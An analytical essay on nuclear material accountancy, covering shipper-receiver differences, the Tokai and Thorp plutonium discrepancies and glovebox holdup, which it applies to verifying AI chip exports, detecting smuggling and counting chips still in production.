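The sender and the receiver of a shipment of chips or uranium each record the amount. Neither party controls both records, so comparing them is a check on each. Nuclear accountants call the gap between the two amounts the shipper-receiver difference (SRD).

### The difference and its test

The IAEA defines the SRD as the amount the sender states for a batch minus the amount the receiver measures. If the sender states 100 kg for a drum of uranium oxide and the receiver measures 95 kg, the SRD is 5 kg. As with MUF, a positive value is an apparent loss.

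Inspectors test the SRD against sigma-SRD, the standard deviation that it would have from measurement error alone. If the two parties' errors are independent,

sigma-SRD = √(sender's σ² + receiver's σ²)

Suppose each party's measurement has an error of 0.2%. For a 100 kg drum, sigma-SRD is then 0.28 kg, and a test with a 5% false-alarm probability has a threshold of 0.47 kg. A difference of 5 kg is more than ten times the threshold. If both parties calibrated their scales against the same faulty weight, the shared error would cancel in the difference, so their figures could agree even though both were wrong.

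The SRD has its own line in the accounts. For example, CNIC's *Data*, a page on Japan's 2004 plutonium inventory by a Tokyo group critical of nuclear power, lists MUF, decay and waste separately from an SRD that lowered a fuel plant's inventory by 0.4 kg. Once the receiver has booked the SRD, his inventory rests on his own measurement. If material disappears before he measures it, the loss can appear only in the SRD, not in his MUF. The IAEA therefore lists "diversion into SRD" as a concealment method. It works like diversion into MUF, except that the diverter takes material that is moving between balance areas. Inspectors also add up the SRDs of successive periods, because a small loss from every shipment may show only in the total.

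### Comparing a calculation with a measurement

A power station calculates how much plutonium is in its spent fuel with a burn-up code, a program that works from the reactor's operating history. It can't weigh the plutonium because it forms inside the fuel while the reactor runs, and the fuel is too radioactive to open. The reprocessing plant later cuts up the fuel, dissolves it in acid, removes the solid residue, and measures the solution in an accountancy tank.

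In an illustrative example, a station sends 20 consignments of 50 kg of plutonium each. Its code has the same 2% error for every consignment, and the receiving plant's measurements have a random error of 0.5%. For one consignment, sigma-SRD is 1.03 kg, almost all of it from the code. For all 20, it is about 20 kg, because the code's errors add up instead of canceling. A test on the total would detect a loss of 8 kg only about 11% of the time, and better instruments at the plant would hardly improve that.

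The plutonium also decays while the fuel is in storage. If 10% of the plutonium is plutonium-241 and the fuel is stored for two years before anyone measures it, nearly 1% of the plutonium turns into americium. This decay looks like a loss unless the accountants correct for it.

Counting the fuel on arrival would reveal a missing assembly. The SRD matters most for the steps between that count and the accountancy tank, during which the plant turns countable items into liquid. At both Tokai and Thorp, material went missing in those steps.

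### The 206 kg gap at Tokai

On 28 January 2003, Japan's science ministry reported that the cumulative SRD at the Tokai reprocessing plant had reached 206 kg of plutonium between the plant's opening in 1977 and September 2002. The plant had extracted 6,890 kg by then, according to Dawn's *Plutonium ‘missing’ at Japanese N-plant* (2003), so the gap was nearly 3%. On average, it had grown by about 8 kg, or one significant quantity, a year. The government denied that anyone could have illicitly removed plutonium, according to the Japan Times.

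The ministry published a revised account on 1 April, MEXT's *核燃料サイクル開発機構 東海再処理施設における計量管理の改善状況* (2003). It attributed 147 kg of the gap to three causes.

| Where the plutonium went | Amount | How the investigators arrived at it |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck to hulls, the cut pieces of metal tube that had held the fuel | 12 kg | A neutron monitor developed with the Los Alamos laboratory |
| Decayed before the plant measured it | 29 kg | A correction for the years before 1994, when accountants began to exclude decay from the SRD |
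| Went into liquid waste without passing through the accountancy tank | 106 kg | Analysis of the waste tanks and of waste already sent to be turned into glass |
| Still unexplained | 59 kg | – |

The plant filtered the dissolved fuel before measuring it. When staff washed the filters, residue containing plutonium went directly to the tanks for highly radioactive waste. Improved analysis found 94 kg of plutonium in those tanks, and the plant had already sent another 17 kg to be turned into glass. About 4 kg of this total had passed through the accountancy tank first, and the remaining 106 kg (the figures are rounded) had not.

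Each of these causes made the receiver's figure too low and never too high, so the differences accumulated for 25 years instead of cancelling.

MEXT judged that the remaining 59 kg, about 0.9% of the plutonium processed, was reasonable given the errors in the calculations and measurements. At a 5% false-alarm rate, 59 kg is significant unless sigma-SRD is above 36 kg, about 0.5% of the plutonium processed. A bias of that size in the burn-up codes seems possible, so MEXT's judgement is plausible. But with a sigma-SRD of 36 kg, the upper 95% confidence limit on the loss would be about 118 kg, or nearly 15 significant quantities, so the accounts alone could not rule out a diversion. According to MEXT, the IAEA confirmed the revised figures and saw no risk of diversion, based partly on its seals, cameras and inspections.

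Lyman doubts that Japan could know the corrections so precisely, since plutonium in hulls and liquid waste is hard to measure and the original mix of isotopes was uncertain. His doubt is reasonable. If the 106 kg in the waste were uncertain by only 10% (an illustrative figure), the error in that entry alone would exceed one significant quantity. The investigation found credible explanations for where most of the plutonium went, but its figures look more exact than they can be. MEXT conceded that the correction had taken too long.

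### The leak at Thorp

Two years later, a similar difference turned out to be a real loss. The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (Thorp) at Sellafield, in north-west England, calculated the contents of arriving fuel from reactor records, then weighed the dissolved fuel in two accountancy tanks hung from load cells. Burrows, Phillips and Milliken (2006), in *The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant at Sellafield*, explain that from 1996 operators stirred the tanks for longer, and when only partly full, to see whether this made the accountancy measurements more accurate. The stirring made the hanging tanks sway until the feed pipe to one of them broke from metal fatigue. Fuel solution ran onto the floor of the sealed cell before anyone had measured it.

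Thorp's operator calculated a shipper-receiver difference (SRD) for each campaign, which usually covered one customer's fuel. The normal range was ±0.45%. Nuclear Engineering International gives the dates and results from the operator's board of inquiry.

| Campaign | Fuel processed | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 July to 3 August 2004 | 0.59% | 3.9% on 13 April 2005 |
| B | 9 September 2004 to 29 January 2005 | 3% on 17 March 2005 | An independent check confirmed it |
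| C | 31 January to 25 February 2005 | No significant loss | 9% on 14 April 2005 |

When the 3% result came in, staff put it down to an error in a complicated calculation and kept the plant running. The early figures for campaign C seemed to support this explanation. All the employees interviewed by the board thought a leak on that scale was inconceivable, so they believed the loss had to be a paperwork error. In mid-April, somebody asked for an urgent camera inspection over the weekend, but operations managers did not know the reason and postponed it. On 20 April, the inspection found about 83 cubic metres of solution on the cell floor. The leak had probably lasted about nine months.

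The board didn't consider the 0.59% discrepancy significant, but said that in hindsight it could have been an early sign. If the normal range covered two standard deviations either way, a value that high would occur by chance less than once in 200 campaigns. A prompt recalculation might have revealed the 3.9% months earlier.

Staff could also have tested the calculation-error theory by checking where the fuel came from. According to a local campaign group that Nuclear Engineering International cites, the three campaigns processed fuel from Dodewaard in the Netherlands, Beznau in Switzerland and Unterweser in Germany. A mistake in one station's records would affect only that station's fuel. When three unrelated senders in a row seem to have overstated their shipments, the problem is more likely at the receiver's end.

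The plant also had more direct evidence. Its control system recorded how much solution left the previous tank and how much reached the accountancy tank, in effect an SRD over a short length of pipe. Burrows and colleagues report that the discrepancies grew, but that operators did not routinely check these records and would have noticed the discrepancies only once the leak was large. A sample taken from the bottom of the cell on 28 August 2004 contained about 50 g of uranium per litre. The laboratory faxed the result because a computer link was down, and nobody entered it until after the leak was discovered.

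Livens and Bodel, in *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector*, point out that the accountancy figures could take more than a month to produce after a campaign ended, and that their purpose was to meet non-proliferation commitments, not to monitor the plant. Yet in 2001 the operator, BNFL, and Euratom officials had described near-real-time accountancy at Thorp as "fully operational". After the leak, BNFL said that the accounting system was not designed to track material closer to real time. Lyman calls the earlier claim a bluff. The frequent balances may instead have covered only the stages after the accountancy tanks, in which case they would have missed solution that never reached the tanks, however often the operator calculated the balances.

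Estimates of the loss differ. Lyman gives 19 tonnes of uranium and 190 kg of plutonium. A later article in Nuclear Engineering International, based on the safety regulator's report, gives about 22 tonnes of fuel containing around 160 kg of plutonium. The 190 kg may be a rule-of-thumb estimate, since it is exactly 1% of the 19 tonnes and spent fuel is about 1% plutonium. By either estimate, at least 20 significant quantities of plutonium were outside the tanks and pipes for months but never left the building.

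A patient diverter could have stayed within the normal range. If someone had drawn off 0.225% of the solution, half the normal margin, most campaigns would still have had an SRD below 0.45%. Thorp had reprocessed about 5,700 tonnes of fuel in ten years, so if the fuel was 1% plutonium, the diverter would have collected about 13 kg of plutonium a year. Inspectors would have needed the cumulative SRD to detect the diversion.

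### Exports on one side, imports on the other

Chips that cross a border also leave two records. Economists compare one country's recorded exports with its partner's recorded imports, a method called mirror trade statistics. The IAEA similarly pairs each reported shipment of nuclear material with the report of its receipt, and sends states a statement of the results twice a year. Published customs data usually give totals for a month or year, so nobody outside the customs service can pair individual consignments.

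Applying the method to AI chips is an inference, and the numbers here are illustrative. In one year, country A records $10.0 billion of AI boards and servers exported to country B, while country B records $9.6 billion imported from A. The raw gap of $400 million looks like a 4% loss.

| Adjustment | Change | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | $400 million |
| Remove 2% for freight and insurance from B's figures | +$190 million | $590 million |
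| Allow for more goods in transit at the end of the year than at the start | −$150 million | $440 million |
| Allow for goods that B records as coming from a third country | −$300 million | $140 million |
| Add boards that B's customs officers entered under another code | −$200 million | −$60 million |

Exporting countries usually value goods as they leave, while importing countries usually add the cost of freight and insurance. These added costs make imports look larger than exports, which can hide a loss. A server that leaves on 30 December may also not arrive until January, so the two countries may record it in different years.

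Goods that travel through a trading hub cause more mismatches. The exporter may name the hub as the destination while the final buyer's country records where the goods were made. A chip made in Taiwan and shipped from Singapore can therefore appear in the importer's data as trade with Taiwan, with no matching entry in Singapore's trade with that country.

Customs codes can also differ. The international system has separate headings for integrated circuits, computer parts and complete computers, and none of them covers only AI accelerators. A bare processor, a board and a server can fall under three different headings, and officers in two countries may classify the same board differently.

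The adjustments are estimates and have their own errors. If the freight and timing adjustments are each uncertain by $50 million, and the third-country and code adjustments by $100 million each, the combined σ is about $158 million. A 5% test then has a threshold of $260 million. The final gap of −$60 million is well below that, so the adjustments have removed the apparent 4% loss, although no chips have been located.

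### How much smuggling would show

*Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), from the Washington think tank CNAS, made an early estimate that smugglers would bring hundreds of export-controlled AI chips into China in 2023, and perhaps a few thousand. It estimated that a determined effort could raise this to thousands or tens of thousands a year. Its simulations gave results from hundreds to hundreds of thousands, and it called the estimates highly uncertain.

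The table uses CNAS's price of $40,000 per chip and the σ of $158 million from the trade example. It assumes all the missing chips vanish between the two customs declarations.

| Chips missing in a year | Value | Probability that the test raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | $5 million | 5% |
| 1,000 | $40 million | 8% |
| 10,000 | $400 million | 81% |
| 100,000 | $4 billion | over 99% |

The test has almost no power against the smuggling that CNAS thought likely in 2023, or against the theft of 130 H100s, the goal quantity based on the draft treaty. It could detect only smuggling on the scale that CNAS feared for later years.

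Even then, the comparison would work only if the smugglers left a gap between the two customs records. CNAS's analysis assumes that they obtain chips in third countries and then move them into China. If the importer in the third country declares the chips correctly, that country's import records match the exporter's. If the smugglers then carry the chips into China undeclared, the second journey appears in neither country's statistics, so there is no gap on either leg. Conversely, a large gap may reflect only a change in how one customs service records goods from a trading hub. Mirror statistics can suggest where to ask questions, but they can't be used to estimate smuggling.

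CNAS therefore relied on other evidence, such as reports of underground markets in Shenzhen and a video of a man with four H100s that he seemed to have obtained illegally. This evidence proves that some smuggling happens, but it is of little use for estimating the total, because nobody knows what share of sales people film or report.

### Why dollars don't give a number of chips

CNAS also reports that sellers in Hong Kong and mainland China sold about $570 million worth of American chips to Russia in 2022. That amount could represent about 14,000 accelerators at $40,000 each or 570 million simple components at $1 each, so the value alone doesn't show which kind of chip was sold.

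The problem remains even when a trade flow contains only AI hardware. The $10 billion of exports in the example would be 250,000 chips at $40,000 each. If the true average price were 5% higher, there would be about 12,000 fewer chips, more than 90 times the goal of 130. Prices also vary by model and order size. A server's price includes its memory, ordinary processors and network equipment, so servers with the same eight accelerators can cost very different amounts. Companies may also set prices for tax reasons when they ship between their own subsidiaries.

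Some customs records give a quantity as well as a value, but the quantity may be measured in servers, which can hold eight accelerators or none, or in kilograms.

### Shipping notices with serial numbers

A notice for each shipment would turn this back into an item account. Before dispatch, the sender would give the authority the serial number of every accelerator, the receiver's name and the route. The receiver would read the serial numbers on arrival and send the authority its own list, and the authority would compare the two.

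If a sender lists 1,000 chips by serial number and the receiver confirms 998, the authority knows which two are missing. By value, the same shortfall is 0.2%, far less than the uncertainty about freight costs. Most innocent explanations for a mismatch no longer apply. A notice stays open until the goods arrive, so a shipment in transit at the end of the year doesn't cause a mismatch. A stop in a third country needs its own notice, and neither the price nor the customs code affects the match. The US exporters' monthly reports lack serial numbers and cover only the sender's side.

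The comparison works only if the receiver reads the identification numbers himself. If he copies the list on the delivery note, the SRD will be zero whatever the crates contain. Servers arrive closed, and reading the number stored inside a processor usually requires switching it on. A practical rule would have the receiver count the servers at the loading dock and confirm the processors within, say, 14 days.

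Somebody must also be responsible for looking for unconfirmed chips. At Thorp, the accountants had a correct warning, but the plant kept running for another month. If a notice is still open after its deadline, the authority should ask to see the chips, not just a corrected form. It should also visit some receivers whose lists match the sender's, because a sender and receiver working together can confirm chips that never arrived.

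### Diversion after an honest receipt

Suppose an importer receives 1,000 accelerators, confirms every serial number correctly, and sells 500 of them to a smuggler a week later. The shipper/receiver difference (SRD) stays at zero. To detect the sale, the authority has to check what the importer still holds.

CNAS proposed a way for BIS, the US export-control agency, to do this. Owners of exported chips would register them and report any they resold, lost or destroyed. Every two weeks, BIS would pick chips at random and require their owners to mail them to a nearby US government office, which would check the chips' identities and look for signs of tampering. The deadline would be short enough to make it hard to bring a chip back from China in time.

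CNAS calculates that if smugglers had taken 10,000 of a million registered chips, 229 inspections in six months would give a 90% chance of finding at least one missing chip. It estimates that about 500 inspections a year would cost roughly $11 million, mostly for staff. By the same formula, a 90% chance of detection when only 130 chips are missing would require about 17,700 inspections in six months, or over 35,000 a year. That is somewhat more than the 30,000 a year CNAS assumed when it estimated the cost of its offices.

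Posting chips to inspectors would save them travel, but the owner would have to take working accelerators out of service. CNAS argues that data centres already replace far more chips because of failures than inspections would remove. That is true for the 500 inspections a year it proposes, which would affect 0.05% of chips. But 35,000 inspections would affect 3.5%, close to the illustrative 5% assumed for permanent failures in the write-off example.

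CNAS also suggests exempting purchases of eight chips or fewer, as long as they remain a small part of the market. A smuggler could collect 130 chips with only 17 such purchases.

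## Material and chips still in process

In a fuel plant, a little plutonium powder escapes whenever a machine fills or empties a container or presses powder, and it settles on walls, in corners and inside the machinery. The powder that remains after staff have emptied the equipment for an inventory is called holdup. It stays in the book inventory because no record shows it leaving, but it is missing from the physical inventory unless somebody measures it in place. Lyman notes that it also lodges in cracks and pores, and that only dismantling and careful cleaning resolve the resulting MUF.

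In-process inventory is different because it moves on. Powder that is in a hopper today will be in a pellet next week, so staff can run it through the process or measure it when it comes out. Let H₀ be the uncounted material at the start of a balance period and H₁ the uncounted material at the end. If nobody has taken anything and there are no measurement errors,

MUF = H₁ − H₀

Uncounted material affects the balance only when its amount changes. An illustrative plant starts empty, and its staff never count the powder in the hoppers or stuck in the equipment. They clean the equipment in the fourth year.

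| Year | Powder in hoppers at year's end | Effect on MUF | Powder stuck in equipment at year's end | Effect on MUF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 kg | +5 kg | 3 kg | +3 kg |
| 2 | 5 kg | 0 | 6 kg | +3 kg |
| 3 | 5 kg | 0 | 9 kg | +3 kg |
| 4 (clean-out) | 5 kg | 0 | 1 kg | −8 kg |

Forgetting the hoppers produces one apparent loss, in the first year. Holdup produces an apparent loss every year until the clean-out, when most of it returns as an apparent gain. In a test on a series of balances, the yearly losses look like a theft of 3 kg a year. If a thief had taken 2 kg in the third year, the accounts would show it clearly only after the clean-out, when cumulative MUF from the equipment would be 3 kg instead of 1 kg.

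### Powder in the gloveboxes at Tokai

The best-known case of holdup occurred at the Tokai fuel plant mentioned earlier, the Plutonium Fuel Production Facility. This plant is separate from the reprocessing plant with the 206 kg gap. The Power Reactor and Nuclear Fuel Development Corporation (PNC) built it to make mixed plutonium and uranium oxide fuel for two fast reactors, Joyo and Monju. According to *Experience in mixed-oxide fuel fabrication at the plutonium fuel production facility*, construction began in 1982, and production of Joyo fuel started in November 1988.

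The plant was fully automated. Computer-controlled equipment carried the material between machines in sealed gloveboxes, and *Material Accountancy System at a New Automated Mixed-Oxide Facility* describes how the accounting system took its data from these transfers in real time. Such a system can keep the accounts up to date, but transfer records don't show where spilled powder has settled. Automation also made cleaning harder. Uematsu, Kashiro and Tobita (2002) explain in *Dismantling of Gloveboxes for MOX Fuel Fabrication by a Glovebox Dismantling Facility* that the machinery filled almost the whole interior of a glovebox, so workers reaching in through the gloves had great difficulty scraping out the powder.

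Operators noticed the problem soon after start-up. PNC and the Los Alamos laboratory developed a glovebox assay system to measure the holdup without opening anything. *Holdup Counters for the Plutonium Fuel Production Facility* (Abedin-Zadeh, Miller and colleagues, 1990) describes two polyethylene slabs containing neutron counters. Staff place the slabs on either side of a glovebox and move them with a lifter to cover all of it. Some plutonium isotopes split spontaneously and release several neutrons at almost the same moment. The system counts these coincident neutrons and converts the count into grams of plutonium.

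Converting the count to grams requires calibration. *Portable Gamma-Ray Holdup and Attributes Measurements of High- and Variable-Burnup Plutonium* (Wenz, Russo and colleagues, 1991) reports that staff measured each glovebox with reference samples of mixed oxide inside, then again after removing them. The difference between the two measurements gave the count per gram, and the count that remained without the samples came from the holdup. The NRC likewise recommends calibrating with known amounts of plutonium in representative positions. But nobody knows exactly where the stuck powder is, so the reference samples may not represent it well.

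Wenz and colleagues also checked the gloveboxes with a gamma-ray detector. It measured 17% more plutonium on average than the neutron system, and the ratio between the two results varied by 28% from one measurement to another. They attributed most of the disagreement to the gamma-ray method, because they could only estimate how much radiation the steel machinery absorbed. The check could therefore reveal a large error but not a bias of 10%.

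*Achievement of safeguards development at the plutonium fuel production facility* (1992) described the plant's safeguards as in routine use. Two years later, about 69 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for. *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994), an article in the anti-nuclear newsletter Nuclear Monitor, reports that PNC had expected about 1.5 kg in each of 17 gloveboxes, but that three of them held 43 kg in total. The article mistakes the plant for a reprocessing plant. Its figures give about 14 kg for each of the three, nearly ten times the forecast. The other 14 would then have held about 1.9 kg each, close to the forecast, so most of the unexpected powder was evidently in three gloveboxes.

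### Why measuring in place was not enough

The 15% uncertainty given earlier for these measurements comes from Lyman, who attributes it partly to measurement biases. Wenz and colleagues gave a lower estimate of about 10% in 1991, and a Japanese newspaper reported 5% to 10% in 1994.

The table treats these percentages as one standard deviation and assumes that the same error affects every glovebox. The third column gives the largest loss compatible, at 95% confidence, with the detectors finding exactly 69 kg, when nothing seems to be missing. The last column uses the usual 5% false-alarm probability.

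| Error of the assay | σ for 69 kg | Loss the inspector can't exclude | Chance of detecting an 8 kg loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.5 kg | 5.7 kg | 75% |
| 10% | 6.9 kg | 11.4 kg | 31% |
| 15% | 10.4 kg | 17.0 kg | 19% |

At 10% or 15%, the inspector could not rule out the loss of a significant quantity even if the detectors seemed to account for every gram. At 5%, he could have ruled it out, but he would still have missed an 8 kg loss a quarter of the time.

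The σ for the whole plant depends on whether the gloveboxes shared the error. If each had an independent error of 15%, the errors would partly cancel and σ would be about 3.9 kg. The inspector could then have excluded any loss above 6.4 kg. But a bias from the calibration method would probably affect many gloveboxes in the same way, and repeating the measurements every month would not remove it.

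### Known powder or missing plutonium

The dispute over cutting open the gloveboxes stayed private until the Nuclear Control Institute revealed the discrepancy in May 1994. According to The Independent's *Japan's missing plutonium*, the group asked the US State Department to seek the plant's closure until its safeguards were sound again.

According to Nuclear Monitor, Japanese officials answered that they knew where the plutonium was. They said it was dust inside the gloveboxes and that IAEA inspectors had verified the amount in April, during a routine monthly inspection. "We never expected so much plutonium would remain stuck in the production line," a PNC spokesman said. Officials also admitted that they had known of the problem since 1988, that the accumulation had risen sharply in the past year, and that they had left the discrepancy out of their records of the plant's total plutonium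 until the campaigners raised it. Uematsu and colleagues, who worked for PNC's successor, later wrote only that holdup emerged as a significant issue in 1994.

The IAEA's *Communication Dated 3 June 1994 Received from the Permanent Mission* (1994) contains a protest from North Korea, which was under pressure from the agency over a smaller amount of plutonium. According to the protest, the IAEA had issued a press release saying it already knew about the material at Tokai and that the plutonium remained under safeguards. North Korea claimed that the agency had known nothing.

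That accusation is hard to believe. One of the slab detectors' designers worked for the IAEA, and their paper appeared in 1990. The North Korean document itself quotes a letter in which the Nuclear Control Institute says that the IAEA had recently told Japan to do a clean-out inventory because the holdup exceeded the agency's limits. Nuclear Monitor also names the IAEA as the source of the institute's information. The agency seems to have known about the powder but been unable to make the operator remove it.

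The two sides were partly arguing about bookkeeping. If an operator enters the detectors' estimate in the physical inventory, the holdup counts as found, and MUF may be close to zero. If he leaves it out, the whole 69 kg is MUF. Either way, it is equally uncertain how much powder is in the gloveboxes. The officials were probably right that most of the plutonium was there, since cleaning later brought the figure down. But the April inspection could only have confirmed an estimate with an error of several kilograms, so the critics were right that it didn't exclude a diversion.

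### Cleaning out and rebuilding

In November 1996, PNC announced that its $100 million clean-out had brought MUF below 10 kg. This was more than two years after the public disclosure and eight years after production began. The cost and the delay show why an operator that has stolen nothing might still resist a clean-out for a long time.

The physical work went on until 2000. Uematsu and colleagues describe how PNC replaced eight gloveboxes, each about 3 metres long, 3 metres high and 1 metre deep and weighing up to 6 tonnes. Workers took them apart in a sealed chamber in the basement, partly with a robot arm and remote-controlled tools. Each glovebox took 50 to 100 working days, depending mostly on how much powder was left in it, and produced about 170 drums of radioactive waste. By then no glovebox held more than about 1 kg of mixed oxide, so staff must have removed most of the powder beforehand.

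The new production line included a system for recovering powder before it could scatter, so that the powder could be returned to a container and weighed. The system did not solve every accounting problem at the plant. Lyman (1998), in *Japan's Plutonium Fuel Production Facility*, considered the drums of impure scrap a potentially greater problem than the holdup.

Engineers at Tokai also found a way to monitor holdup when they could not measure it. The site's plutonium conversion plant used similar slab detectors for monthly inspections, but they weighed about 200 kg each and needed about two metres of clear space around a glovebox. Plastic tents filled that space during renovation in 1998 and 1999. *Development of Safeguard Technology for Plutonium Inventory Verification in a Glove Box* (Nakamura, Hosoma and Tanaka, 2002) describes how staff measured the holdup with the large detectors just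 before the work began, then recorded any change with small neutron counters above and below each of three gloveboxes.

These monitors could detect movements of 8 to 90 g of plutonium, depending on the glovebox and the position. They were this sensitive because an error in the original measurement doesn't affect a comparison of today's count with yesterday's. For the same reason, they could not measure how much plutonium was there in the first place.

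The counts also drifted. In one glovebox, the upper detector's count rose by 32% in about a year, mainly because the powder absorbed moisture, which makes it emit more neutrons. Based on the sensitivity figures from Nakamura and colleagues, it would have taken more than 1 kg of added plutonium to produce the same rise. The monitor was good at detecting a sudden removal, but the drift might have hidden the loss if somebody had scraped out a few grams at a time.

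Japan now publishes some of the figures that were missing in 1994. For 2004, the government at first reported a single decrease of 9 kg from "internal processes" at the fuel plant, and CNIC complained that such a total meant little. *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) separates decay from MUF and lists plutonium sticking to equipment as a possible cause of the latter. In 2025, the fuel plant held about 3,900 kg, fed nothing into production and recorded an apparent gain of 0.5 kg. An idle production line adds little new holdup, so the small gain doesn't show how well the line would perform in operation.

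### Chips between the wafer and the rack

Accelerators also spend months in places where a list of finished chips would not include them. No agency counts these stocks, so the comparison below is inferred from nuclear practice and chip manufacturing, and its numbers are illustrative.

A manufacturer ships 100,000 accelerators a month, each with one processor die, and 75% of its dies pass their tests. The amount at each stage is the monthly output multiplied by the time spent there. The figures for spares and repairs assume that customers have two million accelerators installed.

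| Stock | Amount, in accelerators | How to count it | Does it turn over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers in production (three months) | 300,000 | Read the wafer codes and compare them with the list of wafers started | Yes |
| Untested or stored dies (one month) | 100,000 | Count wafers and trays against the test maps; seal long-term stores | Yes, unless the firm is stockpiling |
| Packages waiting for memory or final test (two weeks) | 50,000 | Count the trays and compare them with the dies issued | Yes, but it grows when memory is scarce |
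| Rejected dies | 33,000 more each month | Keep them, count them and retest a sample | No, it accumulates until destruction |
| Goods in transit (two weeks) | 50,000 | List the shipping notices still open and inspect some arrivals | Yes |
| Delivered but not installed (one month) | 100,000 | Count sealed boxes, then open a sample and read the serial numbers | Yes, unless the building is late |
| Spares (2% of installed stock) | 40,000 | Read the serial numbers and seal the store | Slowly; it grows with the installed stock |
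| Repair pool (1% of installed stock) | 20,000 | Match units on the shelves with the returns records | Yes, except for units beyond repair |

The five stocks between wafer and rack total 600,000 accelerators, or six months of production. Three-quarters of these are still wafers, dies or unfinished packages, which may not yet have serial numbers.

An inspector can't estimate the stock of chips still in process from production rates alone. At 100,000 accelerators a month, the factory takes less than an hour to make the 130 needed for the 90-day training run discussed earlier. If the inspector's estimate of how long chips spend in the factory were wrong by one day, the stock estimate would be wrong by about 3,300.

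Stocks that turn over can also cause false alarms. If a memory shortage lengthened the wait from two weeks to six, the number of unfinished packages would rise from 50,000 to 150,000. An account that tracked only dies in and finished accelerators out would show an apparent loss of 100,000. The loss would reverse when the memory arrived, like an error in the count of a plant's hoppers.

### Access instead of measurement

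The comparison with holdup is weakest for stored dies. They sit in trays with a fixed number of pockets, so staff can count them by eye or with a camera, and a second count should give the same result. They can do this without stopping the factory or cutting anything open, whereas at Tokai the IAEA could get a better figure only if the operator dismantled the production line. Checking that the dies are real takes longer, but an inspector can test a random sample.

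The main obstacle for chips is commercial secrecy. An outsider who knows the number of dies in storage can infer when a product will launch and how many the firm expects to sell. Competitors could use the number of rejects to work out the yield and estimate costs. An honest manufacturer has a reason to keep inspectors out, so a refusal alone would be weak evidence of diversion. Secrecy could still delay an answer for as long as the cost of a clean-out delayed one at Tokai.

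Nuclear agreements allow a separate balance area around a process step that involves commercial secrets. A chip inspector could similarly stay outside the production line and record only the wafers that enter and leave. The illustrative factory would start about 2,220 wafers a month. If 22 fewer came out than went in each month, the books would show 264 extra wafers inside after a year, enough for about 11,900 good dies at 45 per wafer. From outside, the inspector could not tell whether those wafers were still in the factory or had left by another route, and the gap would grow each month, like the one at Tokai.

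Unlike powder, wafers have codes, so the rules could require every wafer to come out within, say, six months of starting, either as a tested wafer or as scrap. The inspector would ask only about overdue codes, and the manufacturer could bring those wafers out to the inspector without revealing the production line. The inspector would still have to test some of the wafers that came out on time, because somebody could put a genuine code on a worthless wafer.

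### Yield loss as the nearest thing to holdup

Dies that fail their tests resemble holdup more closely. These failures lower the output of every batch by an amount that depends on the process, and the manufacturer knows far more about the loss than the inspector does. A thief can hide good dies among the failures, just as a thief at a fuel plant can attribute missing powder to holdup in the gloveboxes.

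Statistics on the yield would not reveal a small theft. The illustrative factory makes about 1.6 million dies a year, of which 400,000 fail. If the inspector's estimate of the normal yield is uncertain by one percentage point, he can't distinguish a theft of 16,000 dies from an ordinary bad year. A theft of 130 dies would lower the yield by less than 0.01 percentage points.

Unlike powder in a crack, a rejected die is an object the manufacturer can keep. If the rules required it to keep every reject, about 9,100 random checks would give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing die if 130 of the year's 400,000 rejects were gone. The checks could be quick in factories that cut the wafer on a sticky film and pick off only the good dies. The rejects stay on the film in their original positions, so comparing a photograph with the test map would reveal any missing dies.

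A rejected die may also still be usable. Plutonium stuck in a glovebox is still plutonium, whereas a failed die may be dead, slow or faulty in only a few of its many cores. Manufacturers sell some imperfect dies as cheaper models with the faulty parts switched off. Somebody planning a secret training run might accept dies that fall short of every commercial grade. At 70% of normal speed, 186 such dies would do the work of 130 good ones. The account should therefore treat a rejected die as usable until a test shows that it is dead or an inspector has seen it destroyed.
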